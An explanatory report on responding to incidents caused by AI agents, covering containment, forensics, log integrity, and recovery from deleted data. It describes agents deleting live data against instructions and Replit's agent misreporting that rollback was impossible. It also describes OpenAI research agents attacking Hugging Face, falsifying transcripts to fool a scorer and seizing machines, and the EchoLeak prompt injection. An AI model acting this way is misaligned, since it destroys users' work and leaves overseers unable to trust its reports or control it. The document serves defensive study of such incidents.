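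Matsuoka illustrates this with an invented example with two classes of agent. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so an outbreak confined to that class would die out. But each class can also infect the other. The growth of the whole outbreak depends on the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue in absolute size) of a matrix that lists how many agents of each class one infected agent infects. In this example the spectral radius is 1.092, so in the long run each round of infections is about 9% larger than the last. Isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what they can store lowers the spectral radius to 0.381, so the outbreak shrinks.

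Nobody has publicly documented a complete attack of the kind Matsuoka has in mind, in which a hidden instruction lies dormant across many agents and then makes them destroy data together, but the practical advice doesn't depend on one. Before restarting an agent, responders need to check its memory and scheduled jobs, the credentials it could have copied, the storage it shared and the agents it contacted. They should rebuild the memory from sources they know to be good. If an AI system has escaped its owner's control altogether, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes containing it by targeting the infrastructure it needs to operate.

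### The arithmetic of delay

When an agent does damage at a steady rate, the harm is easy to estimate:

harm = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The harm grows until someone stops the agent or there is nothing left to damage. The deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026 shows how quickly the harm can grow.

The developer had given Claude Code eleven repair tasks on software for analysing stock options, with instructions not to change the working files. The first ten went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links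 that look like ordinary folders but point to other locations on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it reached there.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer worked out that 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The account is plausible, because those two figures sum to the logged total and the junctions explain how a routine clean-up reached the wrong files. But it rests on the developer's word. The press reports all go back to one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

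On these figures, the script deleted about 468 live files a second on average. If it worked at a steady rate, the losses would have grown like this:

| Total delay before the script stops | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 468 |
| 10 seconds | 4,681 |
| 1 minute | 28,088 |
| 103 seconds or more | 48,218 |

The script had finished deleting before the agent told the developer that it had broken something, so a faster decision would have saved nothing. OpenAI now gives its staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm, which is more than 17 times as long as the whole incident lasted.

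Slowing the agent down can reduce the harm. If the system had allowed only ten deletions a second, the same script would have needed over an hour and a half, and a person might have noticed. A better safeguard would block the deletion before it starts by letting the script delete only files stored inside the mirror, not files elsewhere that its links lead to. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that the built-in version does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

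Hardware can also enforce limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a claim by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. At 468 files a second, about five files would be lost during a ten-millisecond delay. But someone still has to set the boundary correctly, and a boundary around the whole disk would not have stopped this script.

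The formula also treats every action as equally harmful. When an agent publishes a password, most of the harm may come from that one action, and any response afterwards is too late. O'Brien and colleagues give the theft of a model's weights as an example of irreversible harm. For actions like these, an organisation has to authorise the stop in advance.

### When a human decision is worth the wait

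An automatic stop can cause an incident, as a cap in Cloudflare's software did in November 2025. Stopping an agent partway through its work can leave a database half converted or a batch of payments half sent. False alarms would make such accidents more common.

Evidence from real incidents suggests the opposite, though not conclusively. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, about 80% involved no stop. When someone could have stopped an agent but did not, the missing element was usually technical. But a collection of harmful incidents will contain many missed stops and few needless ones, because a needless stop may never appear in the records. The figures therefore cannot show how many false alarms a stricter system would cause.

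For each measure, an organisation can compare the harm from waiting for a person with the harm from stopping the agent needlessly. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the harm the agent would do before a person responds, and *C* the harm a needless stop would cause. If the person would make the right decision, an automatic stop is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

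Suppose that only one in 50 alarms about mass deletion is real, and that a person takes a minute to respond. At the rate in the developer's account, waiting for the person would lose an average of about 560 files per alarm. Stopping the agent automatically would delay one task by a minute in each of the other 49 cases. Most organisations would choose the automatic stop. Suppose instead that an agent helping to dispatch ambulances sometimes misspells a street name, and that the only way to intervene is to shut it down. A person should decide in this case, because a needless shutdown could lead to deaths, while waiting a few minutes adds little harm.

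*Deployment Corrections* similarly favours automatic measures when failures happen fast and the thresholds are clear, and human decisions when a case needs careful thought or falls outside the thresholds. It also gives a security reason to wait: a sudden response can alert an attacker before defenders know how the attacker got in. That reason is weaker when an agent is deleting files, because the damage continues while defenders wait.

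In many cases, the organisation can combine automatic and human responses. Software can block the suspicious action and pause the task, then page someone who either releases it or takes a wider measure. A false alarm then delays the task by a few minutes, and people still decide whether to cut off customers, withdraw a model or return it to service. The team also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the page. An evaluation can stay paused, but an agent in an emergency service needs to hand its work to a human operator or a simpler program.

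## Finding out what the agent did and what it damaged

Once responders have stopped an agent, they need to know what it did, what changed as a result, and why it acted that way. Each question needs different evidence. A record of the agent's commands may show that it tried to delete a table, but responders have to check the database to know whether the table is gone. To learn why the agent tried to delete it, they may need its instructions, its written reasoning, and repeated tests of the same model.

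Investigators can overestimate the damage if they look only at what the agent did. During the July incident, agents at OpenAI replaced a trusted piece of test software in the company's package store with their own version. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any job had loaded the replacement. Comparing files from before and after an incident can miss damage, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. One agent downloaded a 731 MB private file from a Hugging Face user's account, and comparing the account's files with a backup would not have revealed the download.

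### Assessing the damage

Responders find changes by comparing the system's accounts, permissions and scheduled jobs, as well as its data, with a saved copy. They need access logs from the service that held the data to find out what the agent read or copied. They should treat any credential the agent could have read as stolen. They also have to check for new ways into the system. For example, OpenAI's agents set up equipment that routes incoming traffic, which may have exposed part of an internal system to the internet.

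The wording of an early assessment matters because a report of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. On 16 July, Hugging Face described the software it publishes as "verified clean", but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

### Three classes of cause

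*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for working out why an agent caused harm. The method is adapted from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions to management decisions. It sorts causes into three classes.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across tasks. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one task: how the user defined it, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe visible behaviour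 and do not assume that agents think as people do. Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors usually create the conditions for them.

In an invented incident, a manager asks an agent to send the October customer list to "Harlow". Her company uses a mailing contractor called Harlow Print and once bought software from Harlow Systems. The agent looks up the name, attaches a list of 4,200 customers, and emails it to Harlow Systems.

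The mail server's log records which attachment the agent sent, to whom and when. Another firm now has a copy of the attached list. Responders have to ask that firm whether anyone opened or forwarded it, and check whether the agent saved the wrong address for future use. Why the agent made the mistake is harder to establish, because each piece of evidence could point to a different cause.

| Evidence | What it might reveal in the invented incident | Class of cause |
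|---|---|---|
| The manager's prompt | She did not specify which Harlow she meant | Contextual |
| Results from the address book | The contractor was missing from it | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs | The code passed on only the first match | System |
| System prompt and its change log | A recent update told the agent to finish tasks without asking questions | System |
| The model's reasoning | It saw both firms and assumed they were the same company | Cognitive |
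| The model's reasoning beside the email it sent | It chose the contractor but entered the other firm's address | Cognitive |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and each needs a different fix. If the contractor was missing from the address book, retraining the model would help little.

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence under three headings. Activity logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, including the model's reasoning. System documentation covers the exact version of the agent, how its developer trained it, and recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after. In their scheme, cognitive errors show up mainly in the model's reasoning and actions, so a developer that keeps the prompts but discards the reasoning loses much of the evidence of these errors. The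 reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

Investigators can test an explanation by running the task again with the same model version, settings and tools, and changing one thing at a time. They should run each version many times, because a single run would prove little. If the agent picks the wrong firm in 40 of 100 runs with the manager's original prompt, and in none when the prompt gives the contractor's full name, then the vague prompt was part of the cause.

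The framework produces hypotheses, and Ezell and colleagues do not test whether it helps investigators reach better answers. They apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model failed to distinguish them from the user's request or distinguished them and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

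Even with full access, investigators cannot always determine the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem.

### Whose action was it?

If the agent in the invented incident used the manager's mailbox, the mail log lists her as the sender. Investigators have to compare the time of the email with the agent's own log to find out who sent it. Agents that share a credential are also hard to tell apart. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used one credential for the package store, so the credential alone could not identify the job behind a request.

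Delegation makes mistakes harder to trace. If the manager's agent asks a second agent to send the list, the log shows that the second agent sent the email, but the mistake may be in the instruction it received.

Giving every agent its own identity and credential solves much of this within one organisation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance on what each record should contain, including the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and its sensitivity, the operation, and the result of any policy check. The system should write the record when the action happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the job, because an agent stopped halfway may never get there. If the record also names the agent that assigned the work, investigators can follow the chain back to a person.

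*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping that chain intact to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents. This suits planned delegation, but OpenAI's agents gave one another assignments on an improvised message board that no orchestration software was managing.

Identities also help less once an agent crosses into another company's systems. Hugging Face's attackers used stolen credentials, so even a perfect record of which account did what would have pointed to the wrong people. In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered whether the attackers had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system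 in which several organisations write to a shared ledger that none of them controls. This makes the entries hard to alter, but investigators would still have to work out which entries belong to the same chain of events.

### The cost of keeping everything

Investigators would like a full log of every agent, but keeping one is dangerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a log can contain the user's task, personal data that the agent looked up, and details from access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. In the invented incident, a complete log would include the 4,200 customers' data, so passing it to an outside investigator without removing that data would repeat the leak.

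Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for a limited period, publish only redacted extracts in incident reports, and give investigators more on request. Companies could keep the logs for longer when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

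A 30-day retention period can be too short. OpenAI opened a security incident about 40 days after the first sighting of the message board, though those agents were internal and not subject to a customer's retention policy. An agent's honest mistake might not count as a policy violation, so it might not trigger the longer retention period.

Trade secrets create a similar conflict. System factors are often the hardest to check from outside, because the evidence is in training methods and scaffolding code that developers want to protect. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes a format in which a company removes secrets from a record, signs a statement covering the redaction, and shares the rest with an auditor. Any later change to the record would be detectable, but the auditor would still have to trust the company's judgement about what counted as a secret.

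### Reconstruction at scale

The Hugging Face breach tested how well outsiders can reconstruct an incident involving hundreds of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

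At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR picked messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

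OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, linked six more to an agent, and could not place one. With a sample of 100, the true share traceable to an exact action could plausibly lie between about 86% and 97%, but the new set was clearly much more complete. METR could make this check only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

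On the third visit, METR learned from the fuller set that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. All the falsifications it saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report. That report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI missed these cases, but neither report explains the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside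 the agreed scope.

The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted information about the scorer, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. METR used an AI to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60 as seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to tell apart.

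All three of Ezell and colleagues' classes appear in this incident. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which is a system factor. Many of the tasks were impossible, which is a contextual factor. The agents also believed that the scorer would inspect their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had set up no such inspection. This error of understanding led to much of the work on the message board.

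Responsibility was harder to divide among the agents. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. Stopping only the agents that touched Hugging Face's servers would have left such a coordinator running.

### What the investigators could not settle

METR reported little about the damage because the extent of the security compromise was out of scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July. The period was longer than the week that Fortune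 reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

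The investigators could not run the research model after its shutdown, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. This made sense as containment, but it ruled out the most direct test of the competing explanations. In a sealed environment, investigators could have given the model solvable tasks, or told it that nobody would inspect its transcripts, and seen whether it still looked for the scorer. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so these experiments are still possible.

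The biggest weakness was the reading of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. METR handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive.

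GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. Hugging Face's own analysis used a model that played no part in the intrusion. A second reading by another developer's model and more human reading of randomly chosen passages would have been useful checks on METR's results. METR still considers the AI help essential because the same investigation would have been impossible in the time available without it.

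### Which records to trust

Most agents keep their log in an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends letting only the runtime, the program that runs the agent, write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

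A common way to reveal tampering is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits an old entry in a hash-chained log, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the organisation has to store recent fingerprints somewhere else. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, so an entry that was false from the start will pass the check.

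Responders therefore need to ask who could have altered a record and who supplied its contents. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out. The second question matters for a model's reasoning, which is still the agent's own account even if a company stores it where the agent cannot reach it.

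The agents' reasoning in this incident was unusually candid, and METR found no sign that they had tried to falsify it. Responders cannot assume that reasoning will be as candid next time. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models learned to hide their intentions when they lost reward for writing about cheating. Responders also cannot expect agents to report one another. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

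The most reliable records come from the services an agent acted on, provided the agent could not use its credentials to change them. In the invented incident, the mail provider's log is the best evidence of where the customer list went. The company's protected activity log shows what information the agent had when it chose the address, and the agent's reasoning may help explain the choice. If the agent later says it sent the list to the contractor, responders should check the mail log before telling anyone that the data is safe.

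## Undoing the damage: backups, reversal and repair

Once responders know what an agent changed, they must work out how much they can undo. They can completely undo a reversible action, such as moving a file to the recycle bin. The effects of a compensable action can't be erased, but a further action can offset them. If an agent pays an invoice twice, for example, the supplier can return the second payment, although the company will have been without the money in the meantime. Nothing can fully undo or offset an irreversible action, such as sending a customer list to a stranger.

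The category depends on the system as well as on the action. In early April 2026, anyone who deleted a storage volume (a virtual disk) on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deleting the same volume through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, erased it immediately, as Abdelwahab explains. Time matters too, since an email is easy to cancel in the outbox but impossible to take back once someone has read it.

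### Rollback, staged deletion and compensation

Rollback appeals to responders in a hurry because they don't need to understand everything the agent did, but it erases the good changes made since the save along with the bad ones. A point-in-time restore loses less because the system keeps a full copy of the data and a log of every later change, which responders replay up to the moment before the mistake.

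Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs software for its users, lets them restore a live database to an earlier moment. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, they can go back up to 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Replit also warns there that restoring the database does not restore the program that uses it. If an agent has changed both, users have to return both to the same moment, or the program may look for tables that no longer exist.

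Rollback can also destroy evidence. According to the Replit documentation that The Stack quoted in 2025, a rollback discarded the user's conversation with the AI as well as later edits and database changes. Responders should save the conversation before rolling back.

Staged deletion puts a delay between the delete command and the deletion itself. In a simplified version of Railway's code that Abdelwahab published, the system schedules the deletion for a fixed time after the command, and the user can cancel it before then. Railway also lets users collect several changes, review them together and discard any they do not want before the changes take effect.

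The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. With a 48-hour delay, a volume that an agent deletes at 18:00 on a Friday is permanently lost at 18:00 on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work. The delay also does not protect data that an agent overwrites.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described compensating actions for database transactions in *Sagas* (1987). A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. To guarantee this, a database often locks the data involved until the transaction finishes. That works well for transactions that take a fraction of a second, but one that ran for hours would block anyone else who needed the same data.

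Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and giving each one a compensating transaction, *C*. If the job fails after step *j*, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot find a hire car, which the trip requires. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller is nearly back where they started, but the airline may keep a fee, and someone else may have found the flight full while the agent held the seat. In a saga, compensating steps like these cancellations offset what the job did without restoring the exact earlier state.

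Programmers usually write the steps of a saga in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so one option is to attach a compensating action to each tool. A booking tool would come with a cancellation tool, and the software around the agent would save the booking number and cancellation deadline each time the agent made a booking.

### Undo as a service for agents

*GoEX* (2024), by Patil and colleagues, proposes building undo into the agent's runtime. The agent acts first, and the user then checks the result and can roll it back if it is wrong. Most safeguards instead ask a person to approve an action beforehand, but people often find it easier to judge an outcome than a piece of code. The runtime also limits the damage an action can do, in case it can't be rolled back.

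Having users check an agent's actions after they run suits edits to a document or a test database. It would have done little for a deletion through Railway's old API, because the data would have been gone before the user checked. The runtime therefore has to determine whether an action is reversible before running it, and hold back those that are not. Users also have to look at the results, and a person who approves every request without reading it may be no more careful when checking afterwards.

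For actions that affect other organisations, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", which includes a means of voiding an agent's action and a way for people to request this. Its example is an agent that often malfunctions and makes incorrect payments. A runtime on the user's computer cannot retrieve money that has reached another account, so the bank, and perhaps the recipient, would have to take part.

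Some people would also abuse a right to reverse payments. A buyer who regretted a purchase could blame the agent, and the seller might already have shipped the goods. Banks would need a deadline and some proof of the mistake, such as the user's instruction together with the agent's payment request. Experiments with AIR, the system that builds incident response into the agent, test a more limited kind of repair, in which the agent tries to fix the damage it caused.

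### Five hundred orders since the last backup

Suppose an online shop backs up its database at midnight. At 18:00, an agent tidying old records deletes the customer table. The shop has taken 500 valid orders since midnight, which are intact in another table.

Rolling back the whole database would restore the customers but erase all 500 orders. It would also return the stock counts to their midnight values, so the shop could sell goods it had already promised to someone else. A better method is to pause new orders, save a copy of the damaged database, restore the backup on a separate machine, and copy only the customer table across. This keeps the orders, but staff still have to re-create any customers who registered that day, using the details on their orders.

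If the agent deletes the whole database instead, the backup contains none of the 500 orders. Staff then have to rebuild them from records kept elsewhere:

1. The payment provider's list shows who paid, how much and when.
2. Confirmation emails show what each person bought and the order number.
3. The courier's records show which parcels have already left.

Perhaps 470 orders match across these records, and a script can enter them again. The other 30 might include orders that customers changed by telephone or agreed to pay for later, so a person has to check them. The script should keep the original order numbers so that running it twice doesn't create duplicates. It also has to skip the steps that normally follow an order, or the shop will charge 470 cards again. Before reopening, staff should compare the rebuilt total with the payment provider's total and correct the stock counts.

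The shop was taking about 28 orders an hour. With daily backups, a deletion could lose up to 667 orders, or about 333 on average if it happened at a random moment. Hourly backups would reduce the maximum to 28. A point-in-time restore could recover nearly all the orders, provided the shop kept the log of changes where the agent could not delete it.

### Four data losses compared

Four recent losses show how much depends on the backups. The last one may not have involved an agent at all.

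| Case | Lost data | Location of the backups | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | Replit's own rollback system | The owner rolled the database back within about a day |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database | On the same volume as the database, plus off-site copies that Railway kept | The owner first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion |
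| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | All 22 tables of a personal project's live database | Not reported | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The method and date are not reported |
| Television edit, October 2026 | The finished edit of a whole series | Not reported, but the backup failed | The edit did not come back. The raw footage survived, and the producers have to cut the series again for 2027 |

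Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. He had told it not to change anything without permission, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked.

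The agent misreported, and the correct answer was already public. According to the documentation that The Stack quoted, a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin called the agent's answer a lie, while Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had no access to the right internal documents. Public evidence does not settle what produced the answer, but a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. Responders should ask the company that holds the data, or try a restore on a separate copy, before accepting that data is gone.

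SaaStr explains that the deletion was possible partly because development and live data shared one database. Replit responded by automatically separating the two.

**PocketOS.** The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, wrongly attributes Cursor to Railway, but a different company makes it. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company agree that the agent found a credential with very broad access and used it to delete the volume. They disagree about why the credential had that access.

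Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says he created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data, and that every token on the platform had the same power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, restricted to one workspace or project, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts support the complaint that a customer could easily create a dangerous token by accident, but they differ on whether Crane could have chosen a safer one.

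Crane and Railway also differ on the backups. Crane pointed to Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Railway later said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that it also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. It does not make entirely clear which copy it used for PocketOS. The recovery appears to have been complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

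The crisis lasted about two days. Many reports say 30 hours, but that was the time between the deletion and Crane's post on Saturday 25 April. At that point Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and the data came back on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. If so, it took most of the two days to reach someone who knew that the data still existed and could retrieve it.

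Less than two weeks earlier, in the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked whether any internal copy remained. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway may have had no usable copy in that case. But Crane's post had millions of views, and a customer with less publicity might have accepted the same answer even if Railway could have recovered the data.

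After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delays the deletion of backups.

A developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a live database so that it could repair the layout of the tables. The agent used Prisma, a tool that can compare two layouts with the help of a "shadow database", a disposable copy that Prisma wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow, and Prisma deleted every table. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July, though one of the reports it lists puts it in early August.

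The command looked harmless because its only stated purpose was a comparison. Prisma's developers responded by changing the tool. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. Upgrading removes this route to deletion, but it does not restore data already lost.

The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the second series of *The Challenge Sverige* after a production company gave it access to the company's server. The premiere was due on 22 November (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of an AI agent (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

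TV4 then investigated and blamed human error. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said no AI was involved and a backup had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports both versions. A named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, although TV4 has a reputation to protect. The case should not count as a confirmed agent incident, but it is still useful for studying recovery because a failed backup has the same effect whoever deletes the original.

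### What a usable backup needs

PocketOS's own backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Such copies help after a bad edit but are lost if someone deletes the volume. Keeping a copy in another building is not enough, because a token with access to the whole account may be able to delete that copy too. At least one copy needs a separate credential that no agent can find, and that copy should preferably be in storage that blocks deletion until a set date.

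An organisation should decide how long to keep backups based on how long it might take to notice damage. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but an agent might enter wrong prices for 40 days before anyone notices. The last good copy would then be 40 days old, and neither of Replit's windows would reach it. Keeping every daily copy for a year is expensive, so many organisations keep daily copies for a few weeks and monthly ones for longer. After a long-running error, responders can restore only the affected fields from an old copy.

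Backups also fail without anyone noticing. The only convincing check is to restore one on a separate machine, open the data and compare it with the original. This drill also shows how long recovery takes and who has to approve it. Crane wants hosting companies to publish recovery times. Customers can ask for a recovery time and a weekend contact before they sign up.

People who use agents on their own computers may have no hosting company to call. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the lost files included a year of lecture notes. A backup on an external drive would protect such files if the user disconnects the drive before the agent starts work.

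### Harm that no backup repairs

PocketOS got its data back on a Sunday, too late for the car rental companies that had needed it on Saturday morning. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and staff could not see who had booked. Crane spent that Saturday helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The temporary repair created more work. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the old backup, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up. Anything the rental companies had entered since the deletion would have existed only in the temporary version, so someone would have had to merge it with the full data when that returned. Switching straight to the recovered copy would have erased the weekend's bookings.

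Lost time is also most of the harm in the television case. Lindqvist said the delay was the only problem because the raw footage survived, but Örn reports the loss of many hundreds of days of work. The editors can remake the programme from that footage, but it will take weeks, and TV4 has lost its November premiere.

Leaked data is different because the original is still in place and the harm comes from the extra copy. If an agent emails 4,200 customer records to the wrong firm, the company can ask the firm to delete them and confirm in writing that it has. This may work if the recipient is honest, but the company cannot verify the deletion. If the records include passwords, replacing them makes the leaked ones useless, which is about as close as a leak comes to being reversed. Customers cannot replace their dates of birth or medical histories, so when those leak, the company can only reduce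 later harm, for example by paying for a service that watches for identity fraud.

The harm from a message can be partly repaired if its readers have not acted on it. Suppose an agent tells 1,000 customers that a product is half price. A quick correction will reach many of them before they order. The company can honour the price or give a refund to those who have already ordered, and honouring it may be better if they turned down another offer in the meantime. The correction should go to everyone who received the original, which is one reason to keep a full list of recipients. A false accusation is harder to correct because some readers will remember it and never see the retraction.

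Some lost opportunities cannot be restored. If an agent withdraws a job application by mistake, the employer might reopen it, but not after hiring someone else. Money can then offset part of the loss, though someone has to estimate what the chance was worth. A person who had a one in four chance of getting the job has lost something of value, even though they probably would not have got it.

Compensation also depends on which losses the supplier agrees to count. Suppose a car rental firm pays $300 a month for its booking software and loses five rentals worth $80 each during a day's outage. A refund for the day would be about $10, while the lost rentals come to $400, not including staff time. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid, so the firm may have to bear most of the loss itself.

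There is little public information about actual payments. LatestLY reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund, and Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit would compensate him, but neither gave an amount. A refund of Replit's fees would not cover the time Lemkin spent on recovery. Lemkin kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. After the recovery, he and Railway spoke of working together to improve the platform, and neither announced a settlement.

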